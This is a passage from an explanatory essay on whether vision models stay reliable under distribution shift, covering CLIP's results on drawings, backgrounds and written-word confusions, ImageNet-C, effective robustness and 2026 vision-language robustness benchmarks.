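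An altered picture like this is unusual but not hard for people to see. The researchers checked the pictures by hand and threw out any that were unclear. The models apparently recognised the animal and gave its usual number of legs instead of counting the legs in the picture. This may also explain the perfect scores on the normal pictures, because a model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer correctly without looking at the legs.

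So a perfect score on easy images can also mislead. An app that names animals can recall the usual number of legs without harm. But a factory that wants to find toys with a missing leg needs a system that looks at each leg, and a test on normal toys would not show whether it does. The tester has to include simple images in which the usual answer is wrong.

Language models show a similar mismatch between hard and easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how difficult people find them. The models did worse on harder problems, but no level of difficulty was low enough for them to be free of errors, and newer models had improved more on hard problems than on easy ones. Newer models were also more likely to give a wrong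 answer where older ones had avoided answering. The tasks did not involve images, so this is only an analogy, but it is evidence against the idea that errors on easy tasks disappear by themselves as models improve on hard ones.

### How far the gap had closed by late 2026

Some of these failures are now much rarer. In 2024, the best Gemini model already scored within about a point of people's score on Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects, though the researchers caution that the objects were available online and might have been in its training data.

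The best model in 2025 scored 20% on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is a large improvement but still leaves about two questions in five wrong. The same model scored only 22.3% on 600 new images generated for *SABRE* to expose current models' weaknesses. A test set built that way can't give an error rate for ordinary use, but the low score suggests that the problem has shrunk rather than disappeared.

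Counting shows most clearly how much the choice of images matters. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), a test run by a company that sells computer-vision tools, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. The individual run scores are all consistent with a test of 74 images, so a 7% error rate would be about five images. In the same month, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reported an average of 16.0% on its counting questions, with three attempts allowed, and 27.5% for the best model. Before its builders added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, eight models had all failed every attempt at 61.8% of the counting questions.

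A buyer can't tell from either result whether current models can count. A shop that wants a model to count boxes on its shelves needs to test it on photographs of those shelves, some nearly empty and some crowded.

The gap was widest on tasks where a viewer has to keep looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 tasks with five images each, including counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models in July 2026, solved 9 of the 85 items, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved two of them without seeing the images, so only a small part of its score can have come from guesses or clues in the questions. Newer models have come out and may do better.

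Whether these images are easy depends on how the tester measures difficulty. They are easy by accuracy, since people get nearly all of them right. But many would be hard by viewing time, because counting regions means following one boundary after another, which nobody can do in a quarter of a second. A tester who sorted images only by how quickly people recognise them would class these as hard, and could miss that the system fails at a task almost any user can do given a little more time.

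## Why a system recognises drawings and cartoons

Two systems that both recognise a cartoon cat can fail on different pictures. One may have learned the shape that cats share, while the other may have been trained on thousands of cartoon cats. The first should recognise cats in a drawing style that was not in its training data, but the second may not. Their scores on cartoons can be identical, so researchers need other experiments to tell them apart.

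### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the cat with elephant skin that Firestone discusses. They wanted to know whether networks recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture (a repeating surface pattern such as fur). An ordinary photograph can't show which, because it contains both. Outlines keep the shape and drop the texture, and networks did much worse on them than people. But these networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have done badly just because outlines look so unlike photographs.

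The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in which the two cues disagree. A program repainted a photograph of one object with the texture of another, using only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had labelled correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers then compared

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

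People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%, and AlexNet had the highest of the four networks, at 42.9%.

This measure leaves out answers that match neither cue, and both people and networks gave many such answers. It shows which cue a system relies on when it succeeds, but a system can have a high shape bias and still fail on most images. For example, a network that named the shape in 10% of images, the texture in 2.5%, and neither in the rest would have a shape bias of 80%.

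Training can change a network's bias towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting to make Stylized-ImageNet. Texture no longer helps predict the label, but the overall shape mostly survives. To check this, they trained a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape. Its five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of images on ImageNet and 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

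A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. These are the scores of two ResNet-50s, again with five guesses per image:

| | Tested on photographs | Tested on stylised images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Trained on stylised images | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The second network did slightly better on photographs than on the kind of image it had trained on, so its success on stylised images carried over to ordinary ones. But it got 17.4% of photographs wrong, compared with 7.1% for the first network. As with the census digits, the system that did better on the unusual images did worse on the ordinary ones.

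This cost is avoidable. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of image and then again on photographs, it got 76.7% of photographs right with a single guess, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. The network trained only on stylised images also withstood almost every kind of distortion better than the standard one. The exception was blur, which would matter if cameras were often out of focus.

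### CLIP and the two explanations

A repainted photograph keeps the proportions of the real object, but a drawing of a cat may leave out most of the cat and exaggerate the rest. ImageNet-Sketch tests whether a system recognises sketches of objects in ImageNet's categories. ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") also includes cartoons, sculptures and other artwork.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which did unusually well on drawings and cartoons. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are closer to those of its own text than to those of other texts.

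To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP measures how similar the picture is to each sentence. It turns the similarities into probabilities with

P(label) = exp(s_label / γ) / Σ exp(s / γ)

where s is the similarity, γ is a constant learned in training, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose there are only two labels and γ is 0.01. If the similarity is 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "pizza", the probability of "dog" is 99.3%. Small differences in similarity can therefore produce very confident answers.

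In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) estimate that a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, and about 68% accurate on them, would score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. One of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models was less accurate on the photographs, at 63.4%, but scored 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69.2% on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which leaves fewer wrong labels to choose from, so the higher score there doesn't mean that cartoons are easier for the model to recognise than photographs.

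One explanation is that CLIP learned a more general concept of each object, which it can apply to drawings much as a person can. Some results on distorted photographs fit this explanation. In *Do machines see like humans?*, Geirhos (2022) reports that standard models trained on extremely large datasets matched or surpassed people on kinds of distortion that were not in the training data. The amount of training data mattered more than the type of model.

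The other, more mundane explanation is that CLIP probably trained on millions of drawings, since the internet is full of them, while ImageNet contains hardly any. If so, ImageNet-Sketch tested the older networks on an unfamiliar kind of image, but not CLIP.

If the first explanation is right, CLIP should do well even if it trains on photographs alone. If the second is right, removing the drawings from its training data should remove most of its advantage.

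### Removing drawings from the training data

OpenAI didn't release CLIP's training images, but researchers can train their own versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, and of 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The duplicates can have added only about one percentage point to CLIP's score (3.1% of 34 points), because it got up to 69% of duplicated sketches right and 35% of those least like anything in its training data.

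The researchers then removed similar images as well as duplicates. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% but still about 30 points above the 14% expected from training on ImageNet. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered the score on that test from 72.9% to 69.5%.

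They concluded that close similarity between training and test images was only a small part of the explanation, and that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and varied collection. But they removed training images individually, so if a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of other animals. They acknowledged that CLIP might have learned how sketches work from the ones that remained.

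Several of the same researchers then tried removing drawings altogether (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, counting an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of a photograph. They used most of these images to train a program to sort the rest. With this program, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's deletions for six test sets at once.

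The new study trained CLIP models on three collections of 57 million images each. It also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, since some supposed renditions were really photographs. These are average scores over several cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
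| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP scored less than half as high on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. Adding clear renditions was enough to restore the score, as the second row shows. The natural-only collection also lacks ambiguous images, which may have contributed to the difference but was not the main cause.

The first two rows are also relevant to whether success on stylised images is evidence of success on ordinary ones. The second model got more than twice as many renditions right as the first but was slightly less accurate on photographs.

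I think the second explanation is stronger, but the first is partly right. A score of 17.8% is well above guessing, so CLIP did learn something from photographs that applies to drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions. The natural-only score may be a little too high, though, because the researchers set the sorting program so that 98% of the images it called natural really were. The other 2% could amount to about a million images, including some drawings.

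Both studies' numbers can be correct. A model may learn from sketches of wolves and foxes how artists draw ears and muzzles, and from photographs what distinguishes a dog. It could then recognise a sketched dog without having trained on one. Testing this would require removing every drawing of a dog from the training data while keeping the drawings of everything else, which neither study did.

The models in the 2024 study were also small and not very accurate. The loss from removing renditions was about the same for collections of 4 million to 57 million images, which is good reason to expect a similar loss in larger ones. But OpenAI's collection was seven times as large as the largest of these, and some later ones contain billions of images.

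CLIP's success on drawings is still real, and a museum that wants to sort its prints has no reason to care whether the system trained on other prints. But the score on ImageNet-Sketch is much weaker evidence that CLIP will recognise images in a style that is rare on the internet, which matters if the museum's collection also includes such a style.

### Neurons that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a word

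Some evidence for a general concept comes from the neurons in CLIP, single units that each respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that many neurons in one CLIP model respond to a theme rather than to a particular appearance. OpenAI's account of the work describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero, whether in costume or drawn. Similarly, a neuron in the human brain responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name.

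OpenAI suggested that this kind of abstraction explains CLIP's versatility. The neuron shows that CLIP represents the photograph and the drawing similarly, but not how CLIP came to do so. A model trained on photographs, cartoons and printed words, all with "spider" in the caption, could develop such a neuron and still be unable to handle a new style of drawing. So the discovery is compatible with both explanations.

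It also revealed a weakness, because if a written word activates the same neuron as the object, adding the word to a picture can change the answer. OpenAI's researchers made CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs, which activated a neuron for finance. A handwritten note was often enough to change the label. The Decoder reported that CLIP labelled an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog pictured with the word "pizza" as a pizza.

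In the two-label example above, suppose the written word raises the similarity to "pizza" from 0.25 to 0.31 but leaves the similarity to "dog" unchanged at 0.30. The probability of "pizza" then rises from under 1% to 73%.

Training on captions probably encourages this. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that around half the images in LAION-2B, a larger collection, contain text, and that around 30% of the words in its captions also appear in the image. Reading the text is therefore often an easy way to match a picture with its caption.

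*From What to How* (2025) looked for such problems more systematically, by finding components inside CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident answers. It found over 220 cases in which something other than the object could mislead the model. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than more conventional classifiers did, but it was much worse with written text and ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Larger CLIP models did better, and fuller descriptions of the labels also helped.

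How much this matters depends on whether the words in the user's pictures name the object shown. A supermarket may benefit, since most packets carry the name of what is inside. A second-hand shop that photographs a lamp on top of a kettle box may get the wrong answer, and a test on cartoons would not reveal this problem.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

CLIP can also fail on ordinary photographs when the background is unusual. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, then removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared one CLIP model's accuracy on different backgrounds. If accuracy varied by more than five points, they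 kept the background with the highest accuracy as "easy" and the one with the lowest as "hard", meaning easy or hard for that model rather than for people.

The final set has about 13,000 photographs of 45 animals. The CLIP model used to build it correctly labelled 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. Its average accuracy across all the animals fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Other CLIP models all lost accuracy too, but less. Larger models and more carefully filtered training data reduced the drop, but using more data did not reliably help. Two chat models that use CLIP to process images, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, lost 8 and 10 points on an easier version with 20 possible labels.

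Many networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than comparable CLIP models, which seemed to reverse the lesson of the sketches. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the photographs with a CLIP model. They repeated the whole procedure with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the order changed. The table shows how many points each model lost between easy and hard photographs:

| | Test built with CLIP | Test built with ResNet-50 |
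| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |

The first two rows compare networks of the same design, and neither was the surrogate in either test. CLIP lost more than its counterpart in the first test and slightly less in the second. Each test seems to select backgrounds that mislead models with similar training data. Neither test supports a general claim that one kind of training makes models more robust.

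It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background itself, because CounterAnimal compares different photographs, and an animal's pose and visibility can vary with its surroundings. The CLIP surrogate correctly identified 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. But a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches.

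Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raised this objection in *Concept Regions Matter* and tried to find the cause of each error. They hid one region of a photograph at a time to see which regions the answer depended on. The CLIP model they tested got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background, which would explain at most about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

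This probably understates the role of the background. Suppose a model recognises a polar bear partly by the snow, and mistakes it for another kind of bear when it is on grass. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the model might have labelled the bear correctly with snow behind it. They noticed a related problem when CLIP recognised one water bird mainly from the water around it and the answer counted as correct.

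Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this more directly by masking out the background, so that it could neither help nor harm recognition. Accuracy rose on all five of their test sets, including CounterAnimal, which suggests that backgrounds cause some of the errors. But one of their methods also crops and enlarges the object, which may account for part of the gain.

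Placing the same birds on different backgrounds gives better evidence that backgrounds matter. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land. For land birds, its accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Agarwal and colleagues also built a test, COVAR, in which an image-editing model gives each object 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no drop for some categories and more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from flaws in the edited images, which were also a risk with Li's pasted objects.

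Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *SwordBench* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds to test methods of adjusting how a model represents an image. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a way to find and switch off the parts of a CLIP model that encode backgrounds, which is meant to make the model depend less on backgrounds. Researchers can only make a repair like this once they know what causes the errors.

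### Controls to ask for

Anyone who presents success on drawings as evidence of reliability should be able to say what the system trained on. Searching for duplicates helps, but the LAION studies show that it isn't enough, because millions of other drawings can remain. They should also estimate how common the style is in the training data, which they can do roughly by hand-labelling a few thousand random images. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection consists of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

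Outsiders can't check the training images of the leading chat models of 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them. A partial substitute is to commission new drawings. This rules out copies in the training data, but the model may still have trained on other drawings in the same style, so some of the new ones should be in a style that is hard to find online.

Tests with conflicting cues need no access to the training data. The tester makes pictures for which two possible explanations of the system's success predict different answers, such as an apple with "iPod" written on it. Vo and colleagues' five-legged dogs are a test of this kind, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still often got such pictures wrong in 2026. The results should include the share of answers that match neither cue, since measures like shape bias leave those answers out. The conflicts should also be ones that the user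 will meet, so a warehouse system should be tested on misleading labels rather than on cats with elephant skin.

The last control is a set of ordinary images with the same categories and the same list of possible labels as the stylised ones. Without it, CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet is easy to misread. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images in each category by how strongly a common cue, such as the usual background, is present, so a tester can vary that cue within ordinary photographs. The gap in accuracy between images with a strong cue and images with a weak one differed greatly between categories, but different models tended to have large gaps in the same categories (average correlation 0.69). A tester can therefore use older models to find the categories that most need checking.

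The ordinary images should include the faults that the user's own cameras produce. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested a CLIP model that scored 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, but 25.5% on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. They also tried more than 20 methods of adapting CLIP to new images during testing. The best one for damaged photographs raised that score to 30.9%, but lowered the score on sketches to 44.3%.

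## Comparing results across different kinds of shift

The CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested did well on cartoons and badly on blurred or noisy photographs. Whether such a model counts as robust depends on the kind of image it will be used on. Researchers have measured the effects of many shifts, including fog, camera noise, mirrored pictures and images from new hospitals, and a good result on one often doesn't carry over to another.

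### Networks that beat people on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on images with one kind of distortion. They then tested each copy on its own distortion and on the others. The test had 16 possible labels, such as "bear" and "truck", so guessing would score about 6%. People took the same test, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

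Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, did little better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Broader training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained further networks on every kind of image except one of the two types of noise. These networks were highly accurate on the eight kinds they had trained on, but only 11% to 14% accurate on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%. A developer could therefore truthfully report success on eight kinds of image, some of them badly damaged, even if the system could be useless to someone whose camera produced a ninth.

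The comparison with people is less complete than the one between networks because the researchers had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. Informal checks suggested that people find it about as easy as uniform noise. The networks' failure to transfer doesn't depend on the human scores.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's photographs, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on them, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

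Some corruptions hurt every network more than others do, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, the 2012 network. For one kind of corruption,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The overall score is the average over all 15 kinds, so a score of 80% means about four-fifths as many errors as AlexNet. These are some of the results:

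| | Error rate on ordinary photographs | Overall corruption error | Fog | Pixelation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 75% | 102% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 78% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 66% | 77% |

ResNet-18 has a better overall score than VGG-19, mostly because VGG-19 does badly on pixelated images and a few other kinds of shift. But VGG-19 makes fewer errors in fog and on ordinary photographs, so it would be the better choice for a harbour camera, though not for a website full of enlarged thumbnails. The overall score weights all 15 kinds of shift equally, but few users will encounter them equally often.

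ResNet-50 has the best score in every column, but its lead over AlexNet shrinks on damaged images. It makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on ordinary photographs and 77% as many on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error rate on ordinary photographs. Suppose a network's error rate rises from 24% to 60% under some corruption, while AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 80%. The corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, but the relative corruption error is 36/36.5, or 99%, because both error rates rise by nearly the same amount. By this measure, the networks developed between AlexNet and ResNet had become no more robust, and did better on damaged photographs only because they had improved on photographs in general.

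### Shifts that occur in practice

ImageNet-C uses a program to damage its images, whereas *WILDS* (2020) collects shifts that occur when systems are put to use. In one of its tests, a system has to recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras that supplied none of its training images. In another, it has to decide whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, using samples from hospitals outside the training set. Earlier research on similar collections suggests that images differ between hospitals mainly because the hospitals stain tissue differently.

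The number of images in these test sets can overstate how much variation they cover. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the tissue test with 302,436 training squares, cut from 30 slides at three hospitals. The ordinary test has 33,560 squares and the shifted test has 85,054. All the shifted squares come from ten slides at a single hospital, so this test can't measure how much accuracy varies from one new hospital to another.

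The ordinary squares also come from the same 30 slides as the training squares. The test on squares from a new hospital therefore changes both the hospital and the slides, and the new slides alone might cause some of any drop in accuracy. Half the squares in each test contain a tumour, so a hospital where the proportion is far lower can't use the overall accuracy as an estimate of its own.

### Effective robustness

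More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a high shifted score may reflect general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and defined

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x. They estimated β by fitting a line to the results of 78 standard networks, which had trained only on ImageNet's usual photographs and without any special method for robustness.

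EfficientNet-L2, a Google model trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the model's effective robustness was 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

A second comparison holds ordinary accuracy almost constant. The standard ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet, and a ResNet-152 trained on about 11,000 of ImageNet's categories scored 76.2%. The line predicts nearly the same ImageNetV2 score for both. ResNet-50 scored 0.8 points below the prediction and ResNet-152 scored 2.1 points above it, so ResNet-152 was about 2.9 points more accurate on the new photographs despite their nearly equal ImageNet scores.

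ResNet-152 has about twice the effective robustness of EfficientNet-L2, but EfficientNet-L2 is far more accurate on both test sets. Effective robustness helps a researcher judge whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general. A buyer should look first at accuracy on the shifted test set.

Effective robustness can even rise while shifted accuracy falls. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes calculated to mislead it. Taori and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 with this training on video, counting a network as wrong if it mislabelled any of several nearly identical frames. These versions averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy on this test was on average 8.5 points lower than without the training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend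 also reporting the plain change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

### Whether artificial damage predicts natural shifts

It is much easier to blur a million photographs than to collect new ones, so it would be convenient if artificial tests predicted natural ones. Taori and colleagues correlated robustness to artificial changes with effective robustness on four sets of unaltered images:

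| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, first set | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, second set | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to corruptions did not predict robustness on ObjectNet's household objects. It moderately predicted robustness on video, perhaps because video frames often have some of the same faults, such as motion blur and compression.

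Measurement noise may explain part of the weak result for ImageNetV2. Most models' effective robustness there was within a percentage point of zero, and an accuracy near 70% measured on 10,000 photographs has a standard error of about half a point. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model was tested on the same photographs.

The same training method can have very different effects on different tests. DeepAugment and AugMix, used together, alter training images in many artificial ways. They raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%. On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness rose by only 0.7 points, from −0.8 to −0.1, but on the cartoons and artworks of ImageNet-R, its effective robustness was 11.2 points with the same combination. It would therefore be too broad to conclude either that training on artificially altered images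 helps with natural shifts or that it doesn't.

Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help consistently. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2 had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is only useful if ordinary accuracy closely predicts accuracy on shifted images, as it often does for standard networks. In Taori and colleagues' data, ordinary accuracy accounted for almost all the variation in scores on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and 83% on the second set of video frames.

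Miller and colleagues found that the relation is close to a straight line on the probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal curve from the model of test-taking. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches out the accuracies near 100%. The constants a and b depend on the shift. Suppose that a is 1 and b is −0.5 for some shift. Then three systems would do as follows:

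| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Errors multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 1.9 |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 2.9 |
| 99.87% | 99.38% | 4.6 |

The most accurate system loses only half a percentage point, but it makes almost five times as many errors.

If a shift follows such a line, models that do better on shifted images also tend to do better on ordinary ones. This gives some support to using the hard-to-easy inference to rank systems. It gives less support to using it to estimate one system's error rate, because that estimate depends on the line's slope and intercept, which nobody knows for a new shift.

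The relation also has exceptions. *Accuracy on the Line* reports weaker correlations for the tissue squares and for some artificial corruptions. The relation bends sharply on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A model's rapid improvement on such a test is a poor guide to how it will improve elsewhere.

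#### Objections to the line

Shi and colleagues (2023) object that the baseline depends on what a model trained on. For example, one of OpenAI's CLIP models appears to have an effective robustness of at least 28 points on ImageNet-Sketch when compared with networks trained on ImageNet. But CLIP's training data probably included many drawings, so a fairer baseline would also account for its accuracy on web images of all kinds.

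Salaudeen and colleagues question why the line appears at all. As Li summarises their argument, it appears when a benchmark keeps the same link between misleading cues and labels in all its parts, and it should break if that link is reversed. Suppose that model A recognises 80% of cows on any background, while model B recognises 95% of cows on grass and 40% elsewhere. Their accuracies depend on how many of the cows are on grass:

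| Share of cows on grass | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (ordinary test) | 80% | 89.5% |
| 80% (new test, similar photographs) | 80% | 84% |
| 10% (new test, mostly beaches and barns) | 80% | 45.5% |

B leads on the ordinary test and the first new test, which seem to confirm each other, but it falls far behind on the third. B leads only when more than about 73% of the cows are on grass. Two benchmarks whose photographs come from similar websites could both be well above that figure, and their agreement would then be very little evidence of which system works better in a barn.

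OODSelect searches shifted test sets for groups of images on which the usual relation does not hold. Li reports that the relations it finds also hold for models left out of the search, so they don't depend only on the models used to choose the images. The method shows that a strong linear trend across a whole test set can hide a group of images on which better models do no better, or do worse, but it can't show how common such groups are in use.

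ImageNot, by contrast, was deliberately made different from ImageNet, and network designs rank in the same order on it. This is compatible with Salaudeen and colleagues' argument, because a design can remain the best after training on new images while an already trained network that relies on grass still fails in a barn. Buyers usually get a trained network, so that failure matters more to them than the stable ranking.

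### Vision-language models in 2026

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 vision-language models on altered images, using 49 kinds of change and 133 settings in all. The models were fairly small ones with downloadable weights, so larger commercial models may do better. Their main comparison covers nine of the models. On 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, these are the average losses in accuracy:

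| Change to the image | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Enlarged, strongest setting | 30.7 |
| Stretched unevenly, strongest setting | 25.3 |
| Turned upside down | 10.3 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, mildest setting | 8.1 |
| Mirrored | 6.9 |
| Colour removed | 3.2 |

Severe-looking damage often did less harm than mild-looking damage. Even the heaviest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by moving nearby pixels around, did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest. The settings differ only in how much blur the program applies, so the extra blur may have smoothed over the displaced pixels. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models are sensitive to spatial changes because they cut an image into small patches, but the researchers didn't test this.

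Some of the losses from mirroring and inverted colours may be correct answers marked wrong, because the researchers kept the same question and the same correct answer for every version of an image. If a question asks who is standing on the left, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, and a model that gives the new answer loses a point. The same applies to questions about colour when the colours are inverted.

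The models also had different weaknesses. Strong camera noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. Strong solarising, which inverts only the brighter tones, lowered Gemma's by 10.1 and the Qwen models' by 9.0. A buyer who expects noisy images has a clear reason to prefer Qwen, but the solarising results would hardly help them choose.

Saxena and colleagues also ran their tests on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, where the losses were much smaller, partly because the models made less use of the pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the original pictures and 24.4% with none, so the pictures added only 7.1 points. Its worst loss from altered pictures was 7.4 points, so it did slightly better with no pictures. On MMBench, its worst loss was 26.3 points, but the pictures added 48.2. Testers should check how a model scores without images before taking a small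 drop as a sign of robustness.

A second study, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models on images without the usual kinds of damage. It used ImageNet-A, pictures of objects with misleading words attached, and generated pictures of animals in odd situations. Several of the models were versions of CLIP with adversarial training, known as "robust CLIP". These averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on one of the sets with misleading words, both lower than standard CLIP. Their adversarial training had prepared them for tiny calculated changes, and the result resembles that of the 2018 noise experiment. SigLIP2, a newer family also trained on captioned images, did best overall.

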